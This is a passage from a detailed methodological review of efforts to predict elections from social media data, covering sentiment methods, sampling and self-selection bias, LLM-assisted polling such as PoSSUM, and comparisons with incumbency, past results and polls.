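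The hand-coded sample does not need the same mix of opinions as the full collection, but supporters of each side must use words the same way in both. If A's supporters outside the sample use "change" in only 50 percent of their posts, the word appears in 32 percent of the collection and the estimate for A drops to 30 percent, although A's real support is still 40 percent.

Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022) later examined these limits in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*. They report that direct estimation becomes less accurate when the meaning of language changes between the coded sample and the rest, or when the language used in different categories is too similar. They also warn that estimates from labelling and counting posts can become more biased as the labels become more accurate. If posts are evenly split between A and B, a method that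 recognises 70 percent of each side's posts is 70 percent accurate and estimates the split correctly. A method that recognises 95 percent of A's posts and 65 percent of B's is 80 percent accurate but estimates the split as 65–35.

Ceron, Curini and colleagues applied direct estimation to politics in Italy and France in *Every tweet counts* (2012). They argued that human coders would catch phrases that a dictionary-based method gets wrong, such as "what a nice rip-off!", which contains one positive and one negative term.

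One study compared the share of favourable tweets about seven Italian party leaders in 2011 with the leaders' ratings in surveys. The survey ratings were 5.7 points higher on average. The correlation between the two measures was 0.93 for Silvio Berlusconi, the prime minister, and 0.75 for Pier Luigi Bersani, the main opposition leader, but practically zero for Pier Ferdinando Casini and Gianfranco Fini. Each leader had only five to seven surveys to compare with, so even the high correlations are uncertain.

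For the 2012 French presidential run-off, the team estimated François Hollande's share of the vote at 54.9 percent, based on 244,000 tweets. He won with 51.6 percent, and the last published polls had given him between 52 and 53.5. For the first round of that year's legislative election, which many parties contested, the team's estimate had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.38 points. Polls from the final week had an average MAE of 1.23 points, and the least accurate had an MAE of 1.93.

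Ceron and colleagues describe this as a "remarkable ability" to forecast elections. An MAE of 2.38 in a crowded multi-party race is far lower than the errors in the 2008 American study, and the team did not weight its sample or use polling data. But the forecast was less accurate than every poll in the comparison. It was too high for the far left and too low for the far-right National Front. The researchers suggest that National Front voters were scarcer on Twitter and less willing to speak openly. Direct estimation cannot correct for this, because $P(D)$ is the share of an opinion among posts, not among voters.

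Across 46 local districts in 13 French cities, an extra 1,000 tweets was associated with a forecast error about a quarter of a point lower, and ten more points of abstention with an error 1.2 points higher. Where abstention was high, more tweets made the estimates worse, presumably because people who stated a preference online then did not vote.

### Ordinary users are harder to read

Some researchers classify whole accounts instead of posts. By 2012 several papers had reported more than 90 percent accuracy in classifying American Twitter users as Democrats or Republicans. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, showed that this accuracy depended on which accounts the researchers had used. Earlier test sets consisted of politicians and people who stated their politics in their profiles or in public directories.

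Cohen and Ruths built three groups of users. They trained the same kind of model on each group and tested it on users from that group who were left out of the training data.

| Group | Users | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy if always guessing the larger party (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors and members of Congress | 397 | 91 | 51 |
| Users who state their politics in their profiles | 1,837 | 84 | 53 |
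| Users who mention politics but do not state a side | 262 | 68 | 60 |

The last column is calculated from the numbers of Democrats and Republicans in each group. For the users most like the general public, the model did only eight points better than always guessing "Democrat."

Even these 262 people were easier to classify than the average user. The researchers began with 10,000 random American users and kept only those who had used a political hashtag and whom at least three of five paid readers had placed in the same party. Roughly 3 percent remained, so most accounts gave even a human reader too little information to identify a party.

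The model failed because ordinary Democrats and Republicans write about much the same things. The two parties' topics overlapped by 37 percent among politicians and 61 percent among ordinary users. The hashtag #obamacare was the fifth most common among politicians but ranked 4,113th among ordinary users.

Training on easy cases did not solve the problem either. A model trained on politicians was 66 percent accurate on ordinary users, according to the paper's results table, though its introduction gives 11 percent. Four years later, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Beyond Binary Labels* that such prediction had still succeeded only in telling publicly declared liberals and conservatives apart.

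Users' interactions may be a better guide to which party they support than the text of their posts. In *Twitter and Polls*, Bhola (2014) tried to classify Indian users by party during the 2014 general election. Methods based on the text of tweets did poorly, while grouping users by whom they retweeted and mentioned was more than 80 percent accurate.

### What language models change

Language models have greatly improved the classification of posts. Ibrahim and colleagues labelled 63,322 replies to tweets by the 2024 US presidential candidates and their running mates. GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro each labelled every reply, Claude-Opus labelled those on which they disagreed, and a person decided the remaining cases. On a sample of 500 replies, the final labels matched the majority view of three human coders 92.2 percent of the time. The models chose among five categories, which is harder than choosing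 between two parties, and they had not been trained on hand-labelled tweets from the campaign.

The study does not score ironic replies separately. The 500 posts presumably included some, and a method that regularly took sarcasm at face value would have struggled to reach 92 percent on replies to politicians. Earlier tests by Ziems and colleagues, which the study cites, found that GPT-4 was better at identifying stance than humour. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024 and probably make fewer mistakes on both.

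A classifier with high accuracy can still get each side's share of posts wrong. If the 92 percent accuracy averaged 96 percent on one side's posts and 88 percent on the other's, an even split would be measured as 54–46, a landslide by recent American standards. Ibrahim and colleagues also report a score that weights all five categories equally. It was lower, at 85.5 out of 100, which suggests that the models did worse on the less common categories. A forecaster would need the error rates for each side, measured on posts from the same campaign.

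Classifying posts more accurately also does not change who posts. Under tweets by the Democratic candidates, an average of 69.2 percent of replies were anti-Democrat and 17.2 percent pro-Democrat. Under Republican tweets, 49.1 percent were pro-Republican and 31.7 percent anti-Republican. Treated as a poll, these replies would have pointed to a Republican landslide, but Donald Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points. Ibrahim and colleagues did not present them as a poll. They concluded that Republican-leaning users replied more actively, and raised bots and the platform's ranking of replies as possible reasons for some of the patterns they found. In the 2008 data, a model that classified every TwitVote user correctly would have put Obama at 87 percent. Some researchers now use language models to fill in surveys on users' behalf, so that they can weight the answers as pollsters do.

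Researchers using newer tools can still mistake the people who post for the electorate. Simoes, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *From Keywords to Clusters*, collected 8,817 comments from 15 YouTube videos that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* posted around the 2024 US election. They grouped similar comments by computer and had GPT-4o name the issue in each group. Immigration and democracy came up most consistently and inflation much less, whereas a post-election survey of more than 5,000 Americans had found that inflation was the top concern in every major demographic group. The researchers took this gap as evidence against the importance of inflation and proposed their method as an alternative to polling. But they could not check whether the commenters were eligible to vote in the United States or had voted. Inflation may also have drawn fewer comments because people comment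 most on what they disagree about, and hardly anyone defends high prices.

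## Who posts, who is collected and who votes

Researchers never collect posts from most voters, and many of the posts they collect come from people who will not or cannot vote.

### From the electorate to the collected posts

Most US adults don't use X, the platform that researchers have studied most. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 21 percent of US adults used X, compared with 71 percent for Facebook and 84 percent for YouTube. Cerina and Duch (2024) would like to add Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to the data in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, but restrictions on access prevent them.

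In a Pew sample of American adults with public Twitter accounts, only 39 percent tweeted about national politics in the year up to June 2019, and a tenth of the users wrote 97 percent of the tweets on the subject. If those proportions still held among the 21 percent of American adults who use X, about 8 percent of adults would post about national politics in a year, and about 2 percent would write nearly all the posts. This estimate is rough because the platform has changed owners and lost and gained users since 2019.

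Even fewer people post on any one day. Pfeffer and colleagues collected every tweet posted during 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million from 40 million accounts. Cerina and Duch report that some 8 million of the accounts were American. Even if each belonged to a different adult, that would be about 3 percent of American adults. Only about one hashtag in twenty had a political theme, not counting the protests then under way in Iran.

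A small share of the people who post about an election write most of the messages. *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey* (Diaz, Gamon and colleagues, 2016) covers every English-language tweet in Twitter's full stream that named Barack Obama or Mitt Romney between 1 August and election day in 2012. The most active 1 percent of users wrote 40 percent of the tweets, and the most active 10 percent wrote 70 percent. The 0.04 percent of users who tweeted about the candidates on more than 90 percent of the days wrote a tenth of the total. Treating each tweet as a poll response would therefore count some people hundreds of times.

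Counting each user once removes this problem. In *More Tweets, More Votes* (2013), DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues tried both counts on 406 US House races from 2010. Each extra percentage point in the Republican's share of tweets went with 0.268 more points of the vote, and each extra point in the share of users went with 0.279. The two figures are so close that heavy users cannot explain the relationship. But counting users still leaves out everyone who did not post, and it is not obvious which side a user should count for. Diaz and colleagues found that among people who posted two tweets in a day, each naming only one candidate, 34 percent had named Obama once and Romney once.

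Counting each account once also doesn't correct for automated accounts, because one person can run hundreds. Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara estimated that about 400,000 automated accounts wrote roughly a fifth of the tweets they collected about the 2016 US presidential election. Their estimate relies on software that labels accounts as human or automated based on their behaviour. It wrongly labels some people as bots and misses some bots, so nobody knows the true figure.

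Other posts come from real people who can't vote in the race. DiGrazia and colleagues searched for candidates' names without using locations, so a tweet from London counted as much as one from the candidate's district. Filtering by location excludes everyone who leaves that field blank. Many eligible people also don't vote, even if they posted about the campaign.

Search terms also miss relevant posts. A search for "Obama" and "Romney" misses a tweet that mentions only "the president" or "Mitt". *PoSSUM* warns that searches can also skew the result. An analyst who collects 1,000 posts about each of four candidates will find that each has a quarter of the posts, even if hardly anyone is discussing two of them. A single search for all the candidates' names avoids this.

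Finally, the platform may supply only some of the matching posts. Twitter's free streaming API never returned more than 1 percent of all tweets at any moment, so it dropped posts whenever a search matched more than that. In 2013 Fred Morstatter and colleagues measured the effect with tweets about Syria from four weeks in 2011 and 2012. The API returned 528,592 tweets, while the full stream contained 1,280,344. The API's selection also reproduced the ranking of the most popular hashtags less reliably than random samples of the full stream did, so it did not behave like a random sample. The API did return nearly all geotagged tweets. For elections, the cap matters most on nights such as debates, when the largest share of users is tweeting about the candidates.

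### How users differ from voters

In a 2017 article, Jonathan Mellon and Christopher Prosser compared British users of Twitter and Facebook with the rest of the population. They used the British Election Study's face-to-face survey of a random sample of people after the 2015 general election. Social media users were younger, better educated and more liberal than non-users, and they voted differently. They paid more attention to politics but were less likely to vote.

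Mellon and Prosser found no statistically significant differences in political attention, values or behaviour between Twitter users and non-users of the same age, sex and education. This suggests that weighting by demographics might correct Twitter data. However, their survey of about 3,000 people included too few Twitter users to rule out moderate differences, and a gap of a few points can decide an election. They also compared people who have accounts, whereas forecasters collect posts from the much smaller group who write about politics.

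People who tweet about candidates differ from voters in ways that change during a campaign. Diaz and colleagues inferred users' sex from their names and their region from their profiles. Men wrote 64 percent of the tweets about the candidates but were 46 percent of voters. On the day of each of the three presidential debates, the number of tweets rose eight- to tenfold, and many of the new posters were women. Compared with the day before, the male share fell by 8 points at the first debate, 5 at the second and 3 at the third. The Mid-Atlantic states, with 15 percent of voters, usually produced about 20 percent of the tweets, but this rose to more than 23 percent throughout the Republican convention.

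These shifts can look like changes of opinion. Exit polls in 2012 gave Obama about 55 percent among women and 45 percent among men. If Twitter users had voted the same way, an 8-point fall in the male share would have raised Obama's measured support by $0.08 \times 10 = 0.8$ points overnight without anyone changing their mind. That effect is small, but sex is one of the few characteristics that researchers can infer from a name. Partisanship would matter much more. If 8 percent of the posters were Romney supporters who stopped posting after a bad night for him, and Obama supporters replaced them, Obama's measured share would rise by 8 points.

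The kind of post also changes from day to day. The day before the first debate, 62 percent of the tweets about the candidates contained a link, often to a news story. On the day of the debate, only 12 percent did, because people were commenting as they watched. Averaging over a long period mixes these two kinds of post, while a short period may contain mostly one of them.

### Why more posts do not remove the error

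In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave an exact formula for the error that self-selection causes:

$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the error, the gap between the average opinion in the data and the average in the whole population. For a two-way race, an opinion is 1 for a supporter of candidate A and 0 for anyone else. On the right, $f$ is the fraction of the population that the data cover, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which is 0.5 when the population is evenly split, and $\rho$ is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and supporting A.

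The formula is an identity, so it holds for any dataset. If $R$ is 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else, the covariance of $R$ and the opinion is $f(\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N)$. Dividing this by the standard deviation of $R$, $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and that of the opinion, $\sigma$, gives $\rho$, and rearranging gives the formula for the error.

Suppose that the population is evenly split, the data cover 1 percent of it and the correlation is 0.005. Then the error is

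$$0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.99}{0.01}} \times 0.5 \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points, so the data put A on 52.5 percent. On the lead over the other candidate the error is 5 points. A correlation of 0.005 sounds like nothing. It arises here if 1.05 percent of A's supporters are in the data and 0.95 percent of everyone else.

Answers from 2.3 million self-selected people, about one percent of eligible American voters in 2016, would be about as informative as answers from 400 people chosen at random. A random sample of $n$ people has a typical error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 2.5 percentage points when $n$ is 400. An analyst who mistook the 2.3 million for a random sample would report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point. Meng estimated the correlation used in this comparison from a large survey of the 2016 election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were slightly under-represented.

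Collecting more posts from the same kinds of people does not reduce the bias. If A's supporters are always about a tenth more likely to post than B's, A's share stays near 52.5 percent whether the data cover 1 or 2 percent of the population. In the formula, $f$ doubles but $\rho$ rises to offset it.

When the data cover a tiny part of the electorate, even a weaker correlation does far more damage. Gayo-Avello's 2,000 Twitter users who declared their 2008 vote were 86.6 percent for Obama. About 46 million people voted in the eight states he studied, and Obama won about 53 percent of the votes for the two main candidates. Meng's formula then gives a correlation of roughly 0.004, smaller than in the example above, but the error is 34 points. (This assumes that the declared voters all came from those states.)

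The formula cannot correct a forecast, because calculating $\rho$ requires knowing the population's true opinion, which nobody can observe before the vote. It does show how much a forecast's accuracy depends on $\rho$.

### Weighting users to match the electorate

Pollsters also have unrepresentative samples, and they correct them by weighting. Suppose 70 percent of the users in a sample are under 45, and candidate A is supported by 60 percent of them and 40 percent of the older users. The raw estimate for A is $0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 40 = 54$ percent. If census data show that only 40 percent of the electorate is under 45, the weighted estimate is $0.4 \times 60 + 0.6 \times 40 = 48$ percent, which puts A behind.

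Weighting by age requires each user's age, which most profiles do not give, and the age make-up of the electorate, which must come from another source. It also assumes that older people on Twitter vote like older people who are not on it. Gayo-Avello's adjustment for age alone removed little of his error in 2008, so weighting needs to cover more characteristics.

In *Less Is More?* (2016), Pablo Barberá matched Twitter users who had posted geotagged messages to voter registration records in 15 states, which gave him nearly 250,000 users whose characteristics he knew. He used this data to train models to predict a user's age, sex, race, income, party and likelihood of voting. He then applied the models to a random sample of 500,000 American users and weighted the sample to estimate approval of the president and support for candidates. The method depends on public registration files that link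 names to party and turnout, and most countries have nothing similar.

### A language model that completes the survey

Roberto Cerina of the University of Amsterdam and Raymond Duch of Oxford replaced the trained models with a language model. It reads a user's profile and recent posts, then picks the most likely answer to each question in a survey about the user's characteristics and vote.

Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, used tweets to estimate how Twitter users voted in the 2020 US presidential election. They had collected about 3 million tweets containing "Biden" or "Trump" from 492,539 users, according to the paper's first draft (Cerina and Duch, 2023). From these they drew 4,459 users who had tweeted at least ten times. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo inferred each user's state, then chose answers for their age, sex, ethnicity, education, income and votes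 in 2016 and 2020, with not voting as an option.

They weighted the answers by multilevel regression and post-stratification (MrP), a method that pollsters use to estimate opinion in small areas. A statistical model estimated how the vote varied with people's characteristics and state, then predicted the vote of each of 117,844 types of person, such as black men aged 55 to 64 in Alabama with a middle income and no degree who voted Republican in 2016. For types with few or no users in the sample, the model used data from similar types. They then multiplied each prediction by the number of people of that type, taken mostly from census data, and added up the results for each state.

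Even this would not have been enough, because 68 percent of the users whom GPT-3.5 assigned to one of the two main parties were Democrats, according to the published counts. Cerina and Duch therefore added a correction based on national vote shares from outside the sample. In a simplified two-party version, suppose polls put the Democrats on 54 percent nationally. The odds of being a Democrat are 68 to 32, or 2.13, in the sample and 54 to 46, or 1.17, in the country. The sample's odds are 1.81 times the national odds, so the correction divides the odds in every group by 1.81. An evenly split group of users becomes 36 percent Democratic.

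The national shares came from FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined conventional polls, so polling largely set the national level. The tweets could mainly add information about how states and groups differed.

GPT-3.5's labels were good on party but poor on turnout. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online task site, labelled the same users. Where both the workers and GPT-3.5 picked one of the two main parties, they agreed 97 percent of the time. But of the 354 users the workers marked as likely not to vote, GPT-3.5 agreed on only 71. The workers and GPT-3.5 also disagreed about the characteristics used for weighting. The researchers estimated that replacing a human labeller with GPT-3.5 would move 590 people in every 1,000 into the top income group. Any errors in the income labels would also make the weights based on them wrong.

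The next table gives the errors in the Republican lead across the states. A negative bias means that the estimates leaned towards the Democrats.

| Source of the estimates | Bias (points) | RMSE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tweets per user, labelled by GPT-3.5 | −5 | 6 |
| Five tweets per user, labelled by GPT-3.5 | −9 | 10 |
| Ten tweets per user, labelled by paid workers | −9 | 11 |
| Survey of the paid workers about themselves | 0 | 9 |
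| American National Election Study | 0 | 3 |
| FiveThirtyEight forecast | −4 | 5 |
| 2016 results plus the actual national swing | 1 | 3 |

The first five rows all use the same statistical model and correction. With ten tweets per user, the method came close to FiveThirtyEight and cost about a cent per user. It did worse than the American National Election Study, an academic survey that costs more than $70 per respondent. It also did worse than adding the actual national swing to each state's 2016 result, but nobody knows that swing before the election.

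Cerina and Duch call the 2020 study a backcast. GPT-3.5's training data run to September 2021, so the model had probably learned the result. This could also explain the gap between the first and third rows, where GPT-3.5 and the workers read mostly the same users. Cerina and Duch credit better labels, arguing that a model that fills in one user at a time would not be adjusting the total to match the election. But the workers labelled the users in October and November 2020 and could not have drawn on the outcome in the same way. The backcast cannot show which explanation is right.

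### The 2024 polls

Cerina's 2024 version, *PoSSUM*, used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. He published five polls during the campaign. He searched X for the candidates' names and, to reach people who rarely discuss politics, for trending topics such as sport. GPT-4o discarded accounts that did not belong to real people in the United States and sorted the rest by sex, age, income, ethnicity and 2020 vote. Cerina stopped accepting users of a type once he had enough of them. GPT-4o then read a few dozen recent posts from each remaining user and filled in the survey for them. The final poll, from 17 to 26 October, had just over 1,000 users.

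The poll picked the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), missing only Nevada. Assuming every contest would go as it did in 2020 would have got 45 right, so the poll caught five of the six states that changed sides. The root-mean-square error of its state leads was 7.3 points overall but about 3 in the seven swing states. Only 61 percent of the actual leads fell inside intervals that should have contained 90 percent. Nationally, the poll predicted that Kamala Harris would lead by about 2 points, but Trump won by 1.5. YouGov, an established online pollster, missed the national lead by slightly more.

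The method was more accurate than some conventional pollsters and less accurate than others. In the states that each firm had polled, the method's RMSE was 0.5 points lower than that of the *New York Times* and Siena College and 1.1 points lower than YouGov's, but 1.4 points higher than Emerson College's and 2.2 points higher than AtlasIntel's.

Errors were larger for groups of voters. Polls showed Hispanic voters moving about 19 points towards the Republicans since 2020, but *PoSSUM* found a shift of only 1 point. Cerina suggests that GPT-4o may have relied on stereotypes and labelled right-leaning Hispanic users as white. *PoSSUM* also overestimated the independent candidates Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Cornel West by 3 points or more across the states. Kennedy ended his campaign and endorsed Trump in August 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended.

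Unlike the 2020 study, the 2024 model did not correct its estimates with current national polls. It still needed the Census Bureau's American Community Survey to count each type of person, a 60,000-person academic survey to estimate how each type had voted in 2020, and official 2020 results for every state. Its state estimates depended heavily on these inputs because 1,000 users spread over 51 contests leave about 20 for each. Maine had four users in the first two polls combined, and Cerina and Duch told readers to discount its estimate.

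They also concede that people who are not on X may differ from X users with the same age, income and past vote, and weighting by those characteristics cannot correct for this. Cerina notes that when a user's posts reveal nothing about politics, GPT-4o has to predict the vote from the user's apparent characteristics and what it learned in training, so a simpler method that gave it only those characteristics might have been as accurate. He proposes testing this by matching survey respondents to their accounts and comparing GPT-4o's answers with their own.

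## Comparison with incumbency, past results and polls

A forecast that each state would vote for the same party as in 2020 would have picked nearly as many state winners in 2024 as *PoSSUM* did. Most earlier studies of Twitter and elections published no such comparison. Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello argued in *How (Not) To Predict Elections* (2011) that forecasters should always make one.

They took the two best-known methods, counting mentions and the word list, and tried them on six hard-fought US Senate races from 2010. For a special election in Massachusetts they had a nearly complete set of 234,697 tweets naming either candidate. For the other five races they had 13,019 tweets from a random sample of Twitter in the last week of the campaign. To turn word-list labels into vote shares, they credited candidate A with praise for A and with attacks on the opponent, B:

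$$\text{share}_A = \frac{\text{pos}_A + \text{neg}_B}{\text{pos}_A + \text{neg}_A + \text{pos}_B + \text{neg}_B}$$

The table gives the Democrat's share of the two-candidate vote.

| State | Actual (%) | Counting mentions (%) | Word list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 47.6 | 53.9 (wrong winner) | 46.5 |
| Colorado | 50.9 | 26.3 (wrong winner) | 63.3 |
| Nevada | 53.1 | 51.2 | 48.4 (wrong winner) |
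| California | 54.1 | 57.9 | 47.8 (wrong winner) |
| Kentucky | 44.3 | 4.7 | 43.1 |
| Delaware | 58.6 | 32.1 (wrong winner) | 38.8 (wrong winner) |

Each method correctly predicted three of the six winners. Both were right in one race and only one was right in four, so an analyst who chose between them after seeing each result could have reported five correct predictions out of six.

Counting mentions made after the vote also made the Massachusetts forecast look more accurate than it was. Before election day, the Republican, Scott Brown, had 46.1 percent of the mentions, and he went on to win 52.4 percent of the two-candidate vote. The researchers kept collecting until the day after the vote, which raised his share of mentions to 53.3 percent. A third of his mentions came in the ten hours after the vote, when people were talking about his win.

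Three correct forecasts out of six is no better than a coin toss. Metaxas and colleagues used a harder comparison, the rule that the incumbent wins. That rule was right in 91.6 percent of the races that incumbents contested in 2008 and 84.5 percent in 2010, a bad year for incumbents. Facebook reported after the 2010 elections that 74 percent of House winners and 81 percent of Senate winners had been predictable from its data, but neither figure is impressive by comparison.

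Comparing 50 percent with 84.5 percent makes the Twitter methods look a little worse than they are, because the 84.5 percent figure includes all the easy races. Incumbents ran in only three of the six races (Nevada, California and Colorado), and all three won. Counting mentions picked the winner in two of those races, and the word list in one. Six races are also too few to be strong evidence. A method that picked 80 percent of such winners in the long run would still get three or fewer out of six right about one time in ten.

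Predicting 50–50 in every race gives more accurate vote shares than either method. It requires only knowing that the races are close, and its MAE is 4.1 points, against 7.6 for the word list, the better of the two. The closeness of the races may also explain why the word list did better than the count, because random labels would give each candidate about half the total in the formula above, which is a good guess in a close race. Metaxas and colleagues labelled 2,259 Massachusetts tweets by hand, and the word list matched their labels on 36.9 percent, barely more than random labels would. It classified 369 of 925 tweets from an organised smear campaign against the Democrat as positive and only 344 as negative.

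### Repeating the last result

Incumbency helps predict winners but not vote shares. Gayo-Avello compares the published Twitter results on vote shares in eight elections with his baseline, which repeats the previous election's result.

| Election | Same shares as last time (MAE) | Counting mentions (MAE) | Sentiment analysis (MAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president 2008, selected states | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
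| Germany 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | – |
| US Senate 2010, six races | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Ireland 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | – |
| Dutch senate 2011 | 2.38 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| French president 2012, run-off | 4.70 | – | 3.26 |
| French legislature 2012, first round | 4.68 | – | 2.38 |

Counting mentions beats the baseline in three of six elections. Sentiment analysis beats it in five of six, though the Irish and Dutch studies also used polling data. The French legislative estimate is twice as accurate as the previous election's vote shares but less accurate than every final-week poll. In the Senate races, the word list is more accurate than the previous vote shares but less accurate than predicting a 50–50 split. Senate seats come up only every six years, usually with at least one new candidate, so the previous result is a poor predictor and easy to beat.

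Singapore bans polls before elections, so a forecast from social media posts would have been more useful there than in any other country in the table. However, past vote shares predicted the result more accurately than the posts did.

The German result, which depends on leaving out the Pirate Party, did not hold in 2013. Counting mentions that year gave a mean absolute error of 7.7 points. Repeating the six parties' 2009 shares would have given 5.0, even though the FDP lost two-thirds of its share and the CDU gained nine points. With 2013 included, counting mentions was more accurate than repeating the previous election's shares in three of seven elections.

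### Tweets and votes in US House races

DiGrazia and colleagues, at Indiana University, had enough races to set tweets beside other predictors. They began with a random tenth of all tweets from the three months before the 2010 election and found 113,985 that named a House candidate. They left out 29 districts where one major party had no candidate. For each of the other 406 they calculated the Republican's share of the tweets about the two candidates, then fitted a line:

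$$\text{Republican vote share} = 37.0 + 0.268 \times \text{Republican tweet share}$$

This line is much flatter than the German rule, under which 80 percent of the mentions means 80 percent of the vote. On this line, a Republican with 80 percent of the tweets would get 58.5 percent of the vote, and one with no tweets would get 37 percent. The line explains 26 percent of the variance, meaning that its squared errors add up to 26 percent less than those from predicting the average result everywhere.

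Incumbents must account for some of this relationship, because people discuss them more and they usually win. DiGrazia and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that also included incumbency, John McCain's share of the district's 2008 presidential vote, mentions on CNN, and the age, race, education, income and sex of the district's residents. Each coefficient in this model shows how the predicted vote changes with one variable when the others stay the same.

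| | Tweets alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Each point of tweet share | 0.268 | 0.022 |
| Republican incumbent | – | 11.06 |
| Each point of McCain's 2008 share | – | 0.776 |
| Each point of white share of residents | – | 0.129 |
| Each point of CNN mention share | – | 0.002 |
| Variance explained | 26% | 92% |

The coefficient for tweets falls to a twelfth of its former size. Tweet share had a standard deviation of about 32 points across races, and a rise of one standard deviation is associated with 0.7 more points of the vote. One extra point in McCain's vote share two years earlier is associated with 0.8 more points.

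The jump from 26 to 92 percent comes from the other variables. The direct way to show what tweets add is to fit the full model again without them, and DiGrazia and colleagues did not publish that version. But a standard formula recovers the answer. When one variable joins a regression, the share of variance explained rises by

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{t^2\,(1 - R^2)}{n - k}$$

where $t$ is the variable's coefficient divided by its standard error, $R^2$ is the share that the full model explains, $n$ is the number of races and $k$ is the number of fitted coefficients, including the constant. The published standard error for tweet share is 0.01, so $t$ is about 2.2. With $R^2 = 0.92$, $n = 406$ and $k = 10$, the rise is about 0.001. Without a single tweet, the model would have explained roughly 91.9 percent of the variance. The standard error is a rounded figure, but even the most favourable rounding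 puts the contribution of tweets at only about 0.4 percentage points.

### The claim of 404 winners in 406 races

In August 2013 the sociologist Fabio Rojas, one of the four authors, wrote in the *Washington Post* that "our Twitter data predicted the winner in 404 out of 406 competitive races". Marginal Revolution's *Fabio Rojas on Twitter as an electoral predictor* (2013) preserves the original wording. In an NPR interview, *Big Buzz On Twitter Means Better Chances On Election Day* (2013), Rojas gave the same figure and credited it to tweet share. He added that anybody with a laptop could now make a forecast that might match or beat a traditional poll.

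Nagler (2013), in *No, You Can't Predict US Congressional Election Outcomes with Tweet Shares*, responded with the team's scatter plot, which has one dot for each race. Many dots show a Republican who lost with most of the tweets or won with less than half. Nagler, a political scientist at New York University, guessed that the 404 correct predictions came from the full model, which included incumbency and McCain's vote, and doubted that even this model had got so many right.

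He was right on both points. Rojas posted a correction, which Brendan O'Connor, lead author of the 2010 word-list study, discussed in *Some analysis of tweet shares and "predicting" election outcomes* (2013). The full model had matched the winner in 92.5 percent of the 406 races, or about 375. The op-ed changed this to 404 out of 435, the total number of House seats. O'Connor calls this an extrapolation. Adding the 29 districts that the study had left out for lack of a major-party opponent, where the winner was not in doubt, also gives 404.

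Tweet share alone picked 72 percent of the winners and missed 111, according to an analysis by Blumenthal and Edwards-Levy cited in Washington Monthly's *How Not to Publicize Your Research* (2013). Always choosing the incumbent would have done far better.

Even 92.5 percent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the races were easy to call. According to Roll Call's *Twitter Can’t Yet Predict Elections* (2013), the Rothenberg Political Report, which rates US races, considered just over 100 House seats "not safe" in 2010. A forecaster who got the 300 or so safe races right and tossed a coin for the rest would have picked about 350 of the 406 winners, or 86 percent. The 92.5 percent is also a measure of fit, since the model was fitted to the results of these same races. Mark Huberty later ran a harder test, using models of this kind to predict a new congressional election.

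The paper's claim of a small association between tweets and votes, beyond what the other variables account for, is still fair. Nagler accepted it and called it interesting. The association was about as strong in August as in September and October, whereas the result of the German count changed with the dates chosen. With tweets as the only variable, the slope was 0.288 across 389 races in 2012, close to the 0.268 of 2010. But the team had no 2012 data on the other variables because district boundaries had changed, so the 2012 result repeats only the relationship without them, which had shrunk by a factor of twelve in 2010 when they were included.

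The true association may be somewhat stronger than 0.022. O'Connor noticed many races in which one candidate had all the tweets, which suggests that some of the counts were tiny and therefore noisy. Random noise in a predictor usually pulls its coefficient towards zero.

The association between tweets and votes may be more useful for explaining tweets than for predicting votes. In *The Tweets-Votes Curve*, a post on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that most House races are predictable anyway. He suggested reversing the analysis, using the vote to measure a candidate's popularity during the campaign and then asking how popularity affects the number of tweets. DiGrazia and colleagues offer one explanation that fits this reading, which is that people talk more about candidates who look strong, even candidates they dislike.

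Two other teams compared models with and without social media data. According to Gayo-Avello's summary, Livne and colleagues' study of the 2010 US elections picked 81.5 percent of the winners using data from outside Twitter, and 83.8 percent when it added the candidates' own tweets. MacWilliams (2015) used activity on candidates' Facebook pages. Skoric, Liu and Jaidka (2019), in *Social Media and Electoral Predictions*, report that this improved on models that had only incumbency and the district's partisan lean. Like DiGrazia and colleagues' coefficient, these results suggest that social media data adds modestly to publicly available information.

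### Averages across many studies

Skoric, Liu and Jaidka's 2019 paper pooled 45 studies of election results. Their larger 2020 version, *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data*, drew on 74 studies, some of which predicted polls instead of votes. The studies' average errors differ a good deal by method. Among these methods, "structure" covers counts of mentions, likes and followers as well as measures of who interacts with whom.

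| Method | Average MAE (points) | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 6.4 | 30 |
| Structure | 5.0 | 103 |
| Word lists and structure | 4.8 | 5 |
| Trained models | 3.6 | 74 |
| Trained models and structure | 2.1 | 20 |

The spread within each method is wide. In the 2019 paper the average MAE was 4.47 points with a standard deviation of 4.17, so many results were close to zero and many others were close to ten points. The 2020 tables list much smaller numbers under "SD", but these look like standard errors, because multiplying them by the square root of the number of estimates gives about 4 points in every case. Both papers conclude that predictions from social media are on average less accurate than surveys.

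Social media forecasts may also be little better than assuming that each party will repeat its last vote share. The 2020 average error for predictions of vote shares is 4.8 points, while that assumption has an average error of 5.0 points over Gayo-Avello's eight elections. The two figures cover different elections, so the comparison is only rough.

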